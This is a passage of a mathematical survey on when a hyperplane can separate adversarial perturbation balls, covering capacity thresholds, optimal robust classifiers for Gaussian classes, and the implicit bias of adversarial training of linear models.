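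These radii are tiny compared with the distances between the points. For 3,072 standard Gaussian points in 3,072 dimensions with random labels, setting α(κ) = 1 gives a largest linearly separable radius of about 0.47. Two of these points are typically √(2 × 3072) ≈ 78 apart, and the balls stay disjoint up to a radius of more than 35. A nonlinear classifier could therefore be correct on balls with over 70 times the largest radius that a hyperplane can separate. With fewer points, a hyperplane can separate larger balls. For margins above 2, α(κ) is almost exactly 1/(1 + κ²), so the largest radius is about √(d/n − 1). For 300 points in 3,072 dimensions, that is about 3.

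Gardner used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that gives precise predictions but does not rigorously prove them. A theorem about Gaussian mixtures leads to the same formula.

### Two classes with different means

When labels are random, a hyperplane can separate the classes only by chance. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi study classes with different means. Each input in the class y = ±1 is normally distributed with mean yμ and, in the main version of the theorem, variance 1 in every direction. They call a training set (ε, q)-separable if some hyperplane through the origin meets the margin condition for ℓp balls of radius ε, where ℓq is the dual norm. After the weights w are rescaled, every labelled score exceeds 1 while ‖w‖q is at most 1/ε, so a larger radius lowers the limit on the norm of the weights.

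The theorem assumes that n and d grow with n/d tending to a constant δ, that the length ‖μ‖₂ tends to a finite value V, and that ε stays proportional to ‖μ‖p. Under these conditions, there is a threshold δ* such that the probability that the training set is (ε, q)-separable tends to 1 if δ < δ* and to 0 if δ > δ*.

To compute the threshold, split the weight vector into a component θ along the mean and a perpendicular part z of length at most a:

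δ* = max over a ≥ 0 and θ of ω(a, θ)² / E[(1 − Vθ + √(a² + θ²) g)₊²]

In this formula, g is a standard normal variable, and (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. The denominator is again an average squared shortfall, here the shortfall of labelled scores below 1. The numerator measures how much freedom the budget leaves for z. Here ω is the *spherical width* of the set of allowed vectors z, which is the average, over random unit vectors s, of the largest value of z·s in the set. Raising ε shrinks the set and lowers the threshold. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's general statement has a minimum instead of the maximum, but their worked cases use the maximum, which is correct because one suitable weight vector is enough to separate the balls.

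For ℓ2 balls, the threshold has a closed form up to a search over one number. Let u be the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the mean. Their formula can then be rewritten in terms of Gardner's:

δ* = max over u of (1 − u²) α(ε − uV)

Turning the hyperplane's normal w towards the mean adds uV to every labelled distance, so the margin needed from random variation falls from ε to ε − uV. It also reduces the freedom to fit individual points by a fraction u², and the best u balances the two effects. As V goes to zero with ε fixed, the best u also goes to zero and δ* tends to Gardner's capacity, α(ε).

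| Length of the mean, V | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 3.70 | 1.51 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 5.98 | 2.10 |

The entries are training points per dimension. For a fixed radius, moving the means apart always raises the threshold, and steeply. In Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's formula, a longer mean lowers the threshold only when the radius grows with it, though they remark that one would expect a longer mean to lower the threshold. If ε is always half of V, the threshold falls from 2.00 to 1.51 as V rises from near 0 to 1, then rises to 2.10 at V = 2. If the ratio ε/V is fixed at 1 or more, a longer mean always lowers the threshold.

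Robust accuracy on new data can be low even when the training set is below the threshold. With V = 2 and ε = 1, a hyperplane can separate all the training balls when there are two points per dimension, but no linear classifier has a robust accuracy above 84% on new examples. With V near 0 and the same radius, a hyperplane can still separate the balls when there is one point for every two dimensions, but it predicts new labels no better than chance.

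### The ℓ∞ case

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the threshold stays positive only if the radius shrinks as the dimension grows. A weight vector of ℓ2 length 1 that points in a random direction has an ℓ1 norm of about 0.8√d. An adversary who moves every coordinate by ε can therefore shift the score by about 0.8ε√d, which stays bounded only if ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi set ε = ε₀/√d in their ℓ∞ simulations and vary ε₀.

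The threshold has no simple closed form here, because the budget applies to the ℓ1 norm while the Gaussian noise depends on the ℓ2 norm. It can still be computed, because ω reduces to an optimisation over three numbers in any dimension.

For the 3,072 randomly labelled points in 3,072 dimensions, the largest separable ℓ∞ radius is between about 0.011 and 0.07, on a scale where each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. The lower bound comes from the hyperplane with the largest ℓ2 margin, which is 0.47. By symmetry, its weight vector has a random direction, so its ℓ∞ distance from the nearest points is about 0.47/(0.8 × 55.4) ≈ 0.011. The upper bound comes from multiplying each point by its label and averaging the results. By the convex-hull condition, no hyperplane through the origin can have an ℓ∞ margin larger than the ℓ∞ length of this average. Each coordinate of the average has standard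 deviation 1/√3072, and the largest of the 3,072 in absolute value is about 0.07.

With class means, the same upper bound is roughly the largest entry of μ plus √(2 ln d / n). As the dimension and the number of points grow, a hyperplane eventually cannot separate ℓ∞ balls whose radius stays clearly above the largest entry of μ.

### What changes in adversarial training at the threshold

Adversarial training of a linear model also behaves differently below and above the threshold. Below it, some weight vector classifies every point in every ball correctly. Scaling up that vector drives a loss such as the logistic loss toward zero, so no finite weights are optimal and only their direction converges. Above the threshold, the training loss cannot approach zero. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that the optimal weights are then finite and that all optimal solutions have the same standard and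 robust accuracy.

The effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy depends on both the side of the threshold and the norm:

| Norm of the adversary | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | no effect on standard accuracy | standard accuracy rises with ε |
| ℓ∞ | standard accuracy falls as ε grows | standard accuracy rises at first, then falls |

The ℓ2 result is flat because increasing ε subtracts the same amount from the ℓ2 margin of every hyperplane, so the same hyperplane still has the largest margin and training converges to the same direction. An ℓ∞ adversary penalises the ℓ1 norm instead, which changes the ranking of directions and moves the solution away from the one ordinary training would find.

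Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi checked these predictions by running gradient descent in 400 dimensions, with 100 trials per setting. The measured accuracies nearly matched the theoretical curves, which suggests that the limiting formulas are accurate at moderate dimensions. In these experiments, standard accuracy always fell as the number of dimensions per training point grew, on both sides of the threshold. At very large radii, the penalty on the norm becomes so strong that the optimal weights are zero, so the model no longer classifies anything.

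### Perturbations confined to a few directions

Some perturbations can move an input in only a few directions. Turning an object in front of a camera, for example, changes thousands of pixels but has only a few degrees of freedom. The inputs that one object can produce form an object manifold, and a classifier should give them all the same label. Chung and colleagues extended Gardner's calculation to this problem, beginning with manifolds that are D-dimensional balls in a space of much higher dimension d.

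In their model, the centre of each ball and the D vectors that span it are all standard Gaussian vectors, so each has a length of about √d. The parameter R multiplies the spanning vectors, so a ball with R = 1 has a Euclidean radius of about √d. In 3,072 dimensions that is about 55, far larger than any ε in the Gardner table.

For D = 1, the balls are line segments, and the capacity at zero margin is

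1 / [1/2 + (2/π) arctan R]

It equals 2 at R = 0, 1 at R = 1, and 2/3 for lines of infinite length. It is 1 at R = 1 because the two endpoints of a segment, x + u and x − u, are then statistically independent, so n segments are as hard to separate as 2n random points. Simulations in 200 dimensions agreed well with the formula.

For balls of any dimension D, the capacity at R = 1 is 2/(D + 1). We can derive this by considering a hyperplane in a random direction. The labelled distance of a ball's centre from the hyperplane is t₀, and the vector t holds the D components of the unit weight vector along the spanning vectors. All D + 1 numbers are standard normal. The whole ball is on the correct side if t₀ ≥ R‖t‖₂, and the points that satisfy this form a cone. The inverse capacity is the average squared distance from the random point (t₀, t) to the cone, which generalises the squared shortfall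 in Gardner's formula.

At R = 1, the squared length of any vector is the sum of its squared distances to the cone and to the cone's mirror image through the origin. The squared length of (t₀, t) averages D + 1, and by symmetry the two squared distances have the same average. Each therefore averages (D + 1)/2, and the capacity is the inverse, 2/(D + 1).

The cone also shows what happens to individual balls when the hyperplane is at capacity. Each ball has one of three positions relative to the margin plane, which is the separating hyperplane itself when the required margin is zero:

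- An *interior* ball lies wholly beyond the margin plane and places no constraint on the hyperplane.
- A *touching* ball meets the plane at one point. The hyperplane needs only the right tilt to avoid cutting into it.
- An *embedded* ball lies entirely in the plane, which requires the weight vector to be perpendicular to all D directions of the ball.

For segments with R = 1, a quarter are interior, half are touching and a quarter are embedded. As R grows, more balls become embedded, because the hyperplane can avoid cutting a very long ball only by running parallel to it. When R is infinite, the weight vector must be perpendicular to all nD directions. The centres must then be separable in the remaining d − nD dimensions, and Cover's result gives a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D).

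A hyperplane can thus tolerate perturbations of unlimited size if they are confined to a few directions. This is impossible for the full-dimensional balls of adversarial training, because no nonzero weight vector is perpendicular to every direction. They can be interior or touching but never embedded. The formula for D-dimensional balls assumes that D stays fixed while d goes to infinity, so it can't be used with D = d. Gardner's formula with κ = ε is the right one for full-dimensional ℓ2 balls.

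The two theories do agree when D is large and R is small. Chung's thesis gives the capacity in this range as approximately (1 + R²) α(κ + R√D), so a ball acts like a point with an extra required margin of R√D. This margin is much smaller than the ball's Euclidean radius, R√d, because only a small part of the weight vector, about √(D/d) of its length, lies in the ball's own directions. In 3,072 dimensions, perturbations of length 7.8 along 50 random directions are therefore about as hard to handle as perturbations of length 1 in any direction.

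More balls can also be separated when they extend in the same directions. If each ball extends infinitely in its own 50 random directions, the capacity formula allows about 61 balls in 3,072 dimensions. If they all share the same 50 directions, the weight vector only has to be perpendicular to those 50, and Cover's count in the remaining 3,022 dimensions allows about 6,000 balls. Chung reports that when high-dimensional parallel balls exceed a critical radius, the hyperplane with the largest margin changes sharply and becomes completely parallel to them.

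### From balls to general shapes

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, extended the theory to manifolds of any shape. Separability depends only on the manifolds' convex hulls, for the same reason as with finite datasets. The inverse capacity at zero margin always lies between 1/2, the value for points, and 1/2 + D, the value for infinite manifolds. For D = 10, these bounds allow 0.095 to 2 manifolds per dimension, so capacity still depends heavily on shape and size.

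To find the capacity between these bounds, they identify an *anchor point* on each manifold. This point represents the part of the manifold that constrains the separating hyperplane, and it moves as the other manifolds change position. Its typical distance from the centre defines an effective radius R_M, and the spread of its directions defines an effective dimension D_M. The capacity is close to that of a ball with this radius and dimension. For an ℓ1 ball with small R, Chung finds an effective dimension of 2 ln D. With D = 50, the extra margin is about 2.8R, compared with 7.1R for an ℓ2 ball, because an ℓ1 ball reaches its full radius only at its corners.

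These results assume that the manifolds have independent random orientations. Manifolds in real data often vary in similar directions, and *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) extends the replica calculation to that case. Capacity also depends on the relative sizes of the classes. For isolated points, it grows without limit as one class becomes rare, but Chung and colleagues found that this gain mostly disappears when the manifolds are large.

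### Measurements in adversarially trained networks

The theory for general manifolds can be used to measure how the layers of a trained network change a perturbation ball. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) compared a standard ResNet50, a 50-layer image-recognition network, with an adversarially trained version. The adversarial training used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

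They took 100 images and perturbed each one 50 times with FGSM, starting from random points in its ball. The 50 perturbed copies of an image formed one manifold. At each layer, they projected the network's activations onto 5,000 random directions and estimated the manifolds' capacity and width (R_M√D_M). The capacity would be 2 if the network mapped each ball to a single point. Its lowest possible value was 2/50 = 0.04, which it would reach if the 50 points in each manifold were unrelated.

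With balls of radius 8/255, the width grew from layer to layer in the standard network but stayed roughly stable in the adversarially trained one. It also stayed roughly stable in two other adversarially trained networks, one with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and one with an ℓ2 radius of 3. Adversarial training therefore made the layers map small input changes to small activation changes.

Dapello and colleagues also measured whole classes, using 50 classes with 50 images each and a 64-step PGD attack. As the attack grew stronger, the classes widened fastest in the standard network and slowest in the adversarially trained one. Across networks and attack strengths, the capacity in the last layer before classification predicted accuracy well. Direct simulations confirmed the capacity estimates for attacked images, although the estimates tended to be slightly too high when the classes were easy to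 separate.

These measurements concern how well a hyperplane can separate the balls after the network has transformed them. They don't show that a hyperplane could separate the balls in the original pixel space, or that the network as a whole is close to linear. The capacity averages over random labels, whereas the network has to get one particular labelling right. Fifty attacked copies cover only a small part of a ball with over 100,000 dimensions, so the capacity for complete balls may be lower. Dapello and colleagues used single-step FGSM to get more varied perturbations, because 64-step PGD often produced the same perturbation several times, particularly in adversarially trained networks.

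*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures the dimension of the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and relates this dimension to robust accuracy. The set is defined without perturbation balls and can extend far beyond the ball around any one image, so its dimension does not determine whether a hyperplane can separate the balls.

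## When is a linear classifier the best of all robust classifiers?

If two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, and an adversary can move each input by at most ε in some norm, no classifier has higher robust accuracy than the best linear one, measured over the whole data distribution. This holds even for classifiers designed with full knowledge of that distribution. In the earlier example with V = 2 and ε = 1, the 84% limit for linear classifiers therefore applies to every neural network too.

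### The theorem and its proof

Let the classes have means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If the origin is midway between the means, they become μ and −μ, where μ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/2. Suppose both classes are equally common. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that some hyperplane then has the lowest robust error (1 minus robust accuracy) of all classifiers. Their theorem covers every ℓp adversary, and more generally any convex set of perturbations symmetric about zero.

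The proof begins with an adversary that picks one vector z with ‖z‖p ≤ 1, subtracts εz from every + input and adds εz to every − input. Both classes keep their Gaussian shape, and their means move to μ − εz and −(μ − εz). This attack doesn't depend on the classifier or on where each input lies. Robust error counts the worst perturbation of each input, so a classifier's robust error is at least its error under this attack.

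After the attack, the task is ordinary classification between two Gaussians. The lowest possible standard error, achieved by the Bayes classifier, is Q(‖μ − εz‖_Σ). Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and ‖v‖_Σ = √(v·Σ⁻¹v) is the length of v measured in standard deviations of the data. The adversary's best choice is the vector z* that brings the means closest together in this measure. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least Q(α), where α = ‖μ − εz*‖_Σ.

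The hyperplane with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ − εz*) and no offset reaches this bound. The worst perturbation lowers each labelled score by ε‖w‖q. Because εz* is the point of the ball nearest to μ, no other point of the ball has a larger score w·z, so ‖w‖q = w·z*. The perturbation therefore lowers each score by εw·z*, the same amount as the fixed shift, and the classifier's robust error equals its standard error on the shifted classes. It is the Bayes classifier for those classes, so this error is Q(α).

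The same steps work for classes of unequal size. If the + class is a fraction π of the data, the linear classifier needs the offset ½ ln(π/(1 − π)), and the bound becomes the Bayes error of the shifted classes at those proportions.

### The spherical case in numbers

Suppose that the coordinates are independent with variance σ² and the adversary has an ℓ2 limit. The best shift moves each mean straight towards the other by ε, so the lowest robust error of any classifier is

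Q((‖μ₁ − μ₀‖₂/2 − ε)/σ)

For a half-distance of 2 and σ = 1, the error rate is Q(1.5) = 6.7% at ε = 0.5, compared with Q(2) = 2.3% without an adversary.

| ε | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest robust error | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50% |

The same hyperplane, halfway between the means and perpendicular to the line joining them, is optimal at every radius up to 2. At ε = 2, the adversary can give both classes the same mean, and the perturbed inputs then carry no information about the label. A constant classifier, which predicts + everywhere, is optimal at this radius because no attack can change its predictions, and they are correct for half the data. At larger radii, the hyperplane is worse than a constant classifier, with a robust error of 69% at ε = 2.5. For other norms and covariances, a constant classifier becomes optimal once ε reaches ‖μ‖p.

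These limits hold even in 3,072 dimensions, where balls of radius 2 around the training points are still far from touching. A nearest-point classifier classifies every training ball correctly, but its boundary is fitted to the gaps between those points. Like any other classifier, it has a robust error of at least 50% on new examples at ε = 2.

### A proof from Gaussian isoperimetry

For ℓ2 adversaries and spherical Gaussian classes, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* uses a different argument to show that the best robust classifier is linear. It replaces an arbitrary classifier's decision regions with half-spaces. A + input is a robust error if it lies within ε of the region where the classifier predicts −. By Gaussian isoperimetry, among all regions with a given probability under a spherical Gaussian, half-spaces gain the least probability when they expand by ε.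 Replacing the − region with a half-space of equal probability under the + class therefore cannot increase the probability of a robust error on that class.

The same replacement works for the region where the classifier predicts +, using the probabilities of the − class. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about optimal statistical tests, the two half-spaces together cover the whole space, so trimming any overlap leaves a linear classifier.

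Unlike the shift argument, this proof needs a Euclidean adversary, but it gives the stronger conclusion that the linear classifier is at least as good as the original in both standard and robust error. Moving a threshold along the direction of μ therefore produces every optimal trade-off between the two errors.

The same threshold minimises standard and robust error when the classes are equal in size, but when they are unequal, the best robust threshold moves as ε grows. Suppose the + class makes up 20% of the data, the means are at 1 and −1 on a line, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The Bayes classifier's threshold is 0.69, which gives a standard error of 11.2% and a robust error of 20.8%. The best robust threshold is 1.39, which raises the standard error to 13.7% and lowers the robust error to 18.6%. A classifier that always predicts − has a robust error of 20%, lower than that of the Bayes classifier.

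*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) reports another effect of class imbalance, under an ℓ∞ limit. The Bayes classifier's standard error is highest when the classes are balanced, but the optimal robust classifier's standard error can have a local minimum there, in which case a slight imbalance makes it less accurate on clean data. If the coordinates are independent and the entries of μ all have the same magnitude, this happens when ε exceeds half that magnitude.

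A nonlinear classifier could still match or nearly match the best hyperplane. For data on a line, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* proves that a classifier whose robust error is close to the ordinary Bayes error must have decision regions close to half-lines. The theorem assumes that the regions consist of intervals wider than 2ε, and it is weak at large radii, where even the best robust classifier has an error far above the ordinary Bayes error.

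### The robust hyperplane can tilt

The optimal weights are Σ⁻¹μ without an adversary and Σ⁻¹(μ − εz*) with one. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues use the second expression to compare the two hyperplanes. The hyperplanes have different orientations if z* isn't parallel to μ.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the robust weights for an ℓ2 adversary as (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ satisfies τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε. Robustness thus has the same effect on the weights as adding τ to the variance in every direction. The effect is largest for features with little noise, which the Bayes classifier weights heavily.

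Suppose two features are independent, the first with means ±3 and standard deviation 2, and the second with means ±1 and standard deviation 0.5. The Bayes weights are (3/4, 1/0.25) = (0.75, 4), so the classifier relies mainly on the second feature. At ε = 1, the equation gives τ = 1, because the weights (3/5, 1/1.25) = (0.6, 0.8) have length 1. The hyperplane turns by about 26 degrees, and the two features have similar weights.

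Bhagoji and colleagues give an explicit solution for ℓ∞-limited perturbations when the coordinates are independent with variance 1. Each entry of μ moves towards zero by ε, and entries with absolute value at most ε become zero. Suppose that one feature has means ±1, 100 others have means ±0.1, and ε = 0.1. The Bayes classifier uses all 101 features, but the best robust classifier uses only the first. The table compares the hyperplanes in both examples.

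| Example | Hyperplane | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, ℓ2, ε = 1 | Bayes | 0.6% | 19.2% |
| Two features, ℓ2, ε = 1 | robust | 2.0% | 10.3% |
| 101 features, ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | Bayes | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| 101 features, ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | robust | 15.9% | 18.4% |

The two hyperplanes rarely coincide under an ℓ∞ limit. With equal class sizes and independent coordinates, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that they coincide only if all nonzero entries of μ have the same magnitude and that magnitude is at least ε, a condition they consider unimaginable in practice. At small radii, however, the tilt reduces standard accuracy only slightly, because the loss is at most of order ε², so halving ε cuts the bound to a quarter.

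Kumano studied whether a linear transformer, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models, can learn to find the tilted hyperplane for new data. The network receives labelled, unperturbed examples from a new Gaussian task and classifies a further input without changing its parameters. Given enough layers, training tasks and examples, the adversarially trained network approaches the lowest robust error possible for any classifier on the new task. With ordinary training, a gap remains even with unlimited data, unless the Bayes and robust hyperplanes coincide. For a fixed set of examples, the network's output is a linear function of the input, so it could not reach the lowest robust error if the best classifier were nonlinear.

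### Bounds for any distribution

The fixed shift in the Gaussian proof is one way to pair + inputs with − inputs that the adversary can make identical to them. Bhagoji and colleagues extend this idea to arbitrary distributions through optimal transport, the theory of how best to match one distribution with another. Here the best matching is the one in which the most pairs have overlapping perturbation balls. If C is the fraction of pairs in that matching whose balls don't overlap, and the classes are equally common, the lowest robust error of any classifier is (1 − C)/2.

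For a finite dataset, finding the lowest possible robust error reduces to a matching problem. Any classifier must make at least one error on two opposite-class points whose balls overlap, so we look for the largest number of such pairs that uses no point twice. If there are 2,000 points in each class and the largest number of pairs is 400, the best classifier gets exactly 400 of the 4,000 balls wrong, a robust error of 10%.

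Bhagoji and colleagues computed this bound for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three image datasets, and compared it with adversarially trained networks under an ℓ2 limit. The networks' errors exceeded the bound, and the gap widened as ε grew. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, although the bound still allowed better classifiers. The bound does not show what form those classifiers would take. It is zero whenever all opposite-class balls are disjoint, as they are at the usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10, whether or not a hyperplane can separate them.

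### Unequal covariances, several clusters and more classes

If the covariances differ, the first half of the Gaussian proof still gives a lower bound, but the best classifier for the shifted classes is generally no longer linear. Suppose both classes have mean 0 on a line, with standard deviation 1 for the + class and 10 for the − class. The best rule that predicts + when |x| < t has t = 2.16 without an adversary and t = 2.67 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.5, its robust error is 13.9%, compared with 32% for the best linear classifier, which is a single threshold. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, derive optimal robust classifiers for several families of distributions on a line, including normal ones, and find that the boundary can be sensitive to ε.

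Equal covariances do not guarantee that a linear classifier is the best robust classifier if a class has several clusters. Suppose the + class has two equally common clusters with means −5 and 5, the − class has one cluster with mean 0, and every cluster has standard deviation 1. At ε = 0.5 and with equal class sizes, a classifier with two thresholds near ±2.6 has a robust error of about 3%. A linear classifier has only one threshold, and the best one misclassifies nearly all of one + cluster, so its robust error is about 27%.

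With three Gaussian classes whose means lie on a line, the Bayes classifier uses two parallel hyperplanes and assigns the slab between them to the middle class. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* finds the best robust classifier of this form for an ℓ2 adversary, but doesn't prove that this classifier beats all nonlinear ones. The optimal slab is either wider than 2ε or absent. In a thinner slab, every input is within ε of a boundary, so the slab adds no robust accuracy for the middle class and reduces it for the outer classes.

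As a result, a small change in ε can make a class disappear from the predictions. For example, suppose the class means are −3, 0 and 3, with standard deviation 1 and class shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. When ε is just below 0.79, the best classifier of this form predicts the middle class on a slab about 2.8 wide. When ε is just above 0.79, the best one never predicts the middle class, and its robust error is about 31%.

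### How far the robust boundary moves from the Bayes boundary

For more general distributions, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound how far the optimal robust classifier can be from the Bayes classifier. They compare the regions where the two classifiers predict +. Within any bounded part of the input space, every point of one region lies within a distance Cε of the other, where C does not depend on ε. The bound holds for any norm, with two main conditions:

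- The Bayes boundary must be smooth, in a sense that depends on the adversary's norm.
- Near the boundary, the difference between the two class densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from it.

If the boundary has corners or other moderate irregularities, the bound weakens to C√ε. Morris and colleagues calculate heuristically that the robust classifier rounds off the tip of a right-angled corner over a distance of order √ε. Ignoring constants, that distance is 0.1 at ε = 0.01, ten times as far as a smooth boundary moves.

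The bound is of order ε because the optimal boundary balances gains against losses. If the + region expands slightly, the + inputs at distance ε inside the boundary become safe, while the − inputs at distance ε outside become vulnerable. At the optimum, the gains and losses are equal, with a correction for curvature because these two layers of inputs differ in area. If the boundary were much further than ε from the Bayes boundary, one class would clearly outweigh the other in both layers, and moving the boundary back would lower the robust error. In the example with standard deviations 1 and 10, each threshold moves outwards by about 1.02ε.

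The restriction to a bounded region matters even for Gaussian classes. When the robust hyperplane tilts relative to the Bayes hyperplane, the two stay close near the means, but the distance between them grows without limit farther away.

An earlier bound of this kind was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which barely shrinks with ε when the dimension d is 3,072. The new exponent does not depend on d, although C can still grow in proportion to it. A finite-data version needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d.

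The theorem limits how much robustness can flatten a curved Bayes boundary. Suppose that, within some bounded region, every half-space differs from the Bayes classifier's + region by a distance of at least h. If Cε is less than h, no hyperplane can be the optimal robust classifier. So a hyperplane can be optimal for arbitrarily small ε only if the Bayes boundary is flat, as it is for Gaussian classes with equal covariance. At larger ε, the bound no longer excludes a hyperplane, and the best robust classifier may be much simpler than the Bayes classifier, as with the three classes on a line.

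## Which hyperplane does adversarial training of a linear model find?

When many hyperplanes separate all the perturbation balls, adversarial training of a linear classifier with no offset by gradient descent converges to the hyperplane with the greatest Euclidean distance from the balls. Ordinary training finds the same hyperplane if the perturbations are limited in ℓ2 norm, but usually a different one if they are limited in ℓ∞ norm. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, with step size η.

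### The adversarial loss in closed form

The logistic loss falls as the labelled score s = y w·x rises, so it is highest where the score is lowest. The lowest score in a ball is y w·x − ε‖w‖q, which gives the adversarial loss for any ℓp norm:

ln(1 + e^(−y w·x + ε‖w‖q))

Charles and colleagues note that the adversary keeps a convex loss convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

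In a gradient step on this loss, each training point adds the following vector to the weights:

ηp(yx − εg), with p = 1/(1 + e^(y w·x − ε‖w‖q))

The vector g is the gradient of the dual norm. It equals w/‖w‖2 for an ℓ2 adversary and the vector of signs of the weights for an ℓ∞ adversary. The vector yx − εg is the label y times the worst point in the ball, so an adversarial step is an ordinary gradient step on the worst points. The factor p is near 1 for a ball that extends far onto the wrong side of the hyperplane and near 0 for a ball well within the correct side.

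### How it differs from a norm penalty

A common way to keep weights small is to add a penalty λ‖w‖q to the loss. The adversarial loss instead has the norm inside the exponent, which changes the solution. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero with constant strength λ, whereas in the adversarial loss the pull from each point has strength εp, which shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident about that point's ball.

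Suppose a line has a positive point at 1 and a negative point at −1. With a penalty of 0.1|w|, the average loss for positive w is ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1w, which is lowest at w = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. With an adversary of radius 0.1 instead of the penalty, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.9w)), which keeps falling towards zero as w grows.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that the adversarial loss has no finite minimiser when ε is below the ℓp margin. They show that when ε is above the margin, the minimiser is finite and also minimises the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty of suitable strength.

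Their proposition uses the exponential loss, e^(−s), which makes the reason easy to see. Let L(w) be the average loss on the unperturbed points. The adversary multiplies every point's loss by the same factor, e^(ε‖w‖q), so the logarithm of the adversarial loss is

ln L(w) + ε‖w‖q

The adversary thus adds a norm penalty to the *logarithm* of the loss. Suppose w grows in a fixed direction whose hyperplane has ℓp margin m. Each unit increase in the dual norm of w eventually lowers ln L(w) by m and raises the penalty by ε. If m exceeds ε, the sum keeps falling as w grows. If no direction has a margin above ε, the weights settle at a finite ŵ. Setting the gradient to zero shows that a norm penalty on the loss itself would need strength λ = εL(ŵ) to give the same ŵ.

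Every direction with a margin above ε can therefore drive the loss to zero, and the training algorithm determines which one is found. An algorithm's tendency to reach certain solutions among those that fit the data is called its implicit bias.

### Why gradient steps matter

Adversarial training alone does not guarantee a wide margin. Charles and colleagues studied a form of it in which each round adds the worst perturbed copy of each point to the dataset, and the learner then picks any hyperplane that separates all the points collected so far. Such a hyperplane always exists if ε is below the ℓ2 margin.

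They proved that this procedure can take exponentially many rounds even with just two training points, at γv and −γv for a unit vector v. For any m up to ε, the learner can keep choosing hyperplanes with a margin of at most m for

½ exp(c(d − 1)m² / (γ + m)²)

rounds, where c is a constant. A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are all far apart in angle. Each round's perturbed points rule out only hyperplanes close to the one under attack, so an unlucky learner can work through all the others. This is a worst case. A learner that always picked the hyperplane with the largest margin would succeed in the first round.

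Gradient steps avoid the problem. In the simplest version, the learner checks one ball at a time and updates the weights only if the hyperplane fails to put the whole ball on its correct side. The update adds yx − εw/‖w‖2 to w. If every input has length at most 1 and the data have ℓ2 margin γ > ε, the learner makes at most

((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))²

updates before the hyperplane separates all the balls. With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that is 121 updates in any number of dimensions.

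Let w* be the unit weight vector with the largest margin. The proof compares how fast w·w* and the length of w grow. Each update raises w·w* by at least γ − ε, so after T updates w·w* is at least T(γ − ε). Each update also raises ‖w‖2² by at most (1 + ε)², because updates happen only when y w·x − ε‖w‖2 is zero or negative. The length of w is therefore at most √T(1 + ε). Since w·w* cannot exceed the length of w, T(γ − ε) ≤ √T(1 + ε), which gives the bound T ≤ (1 + ε)²/(γ − ε)².

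For the logistic loss, Charles and colleagues prove that the average adversarial loss falls as 1/t in the number of steps t, up to logarithmic factors. A ball with any misclassified point contributes at least ln 2 to the total loss, so once the average over n points is below (ln 2)/n, the hyperplane classifies every ball correctly. The number of steps needed is polynomial in n and 1/(γ − ε). A similar guarantee holds with high probability when each step uses one randomly chosen example and the learner averages the weights over time.

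Ordinary gradient descent can be far slower to reach the same margin. Their example has one + point at (1, 0) and starts with a misleading second weight, such as w = (0, 1). Ordinary training never changes the second weight, because the point's second coordinate is zero, and the first weight grows only like ln t. For the line to be at distance ε from the point, the first weight must reach ε/√(1 − ε²). Adversarial training also shrinks the second weight directly. With η = 1, the two methods compare as follows:

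| Radius and target margin ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 1,100 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.999 | about 5 billion steps | 3 steps |

The paper's theorem gives an even longer time for ordinary training, at least exp(1/(1 − ε)) steps from this starting point, but the calculation does not support that bound. The time is still exponential, but exponential in 1/√(1 − ε) rather than 1/(1 − ε).

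In experiments on synthetic points and on two species from the Iris flower dataset, adversarial training quickly reached a margin of ε, after which the margin grew slowly. Ordinary training generally took much longer to reach that margin. Adversarial training also lowered the loss on unperturbed data faster, although it was not minimising that loss.

### Speed under an ℓ2 limit

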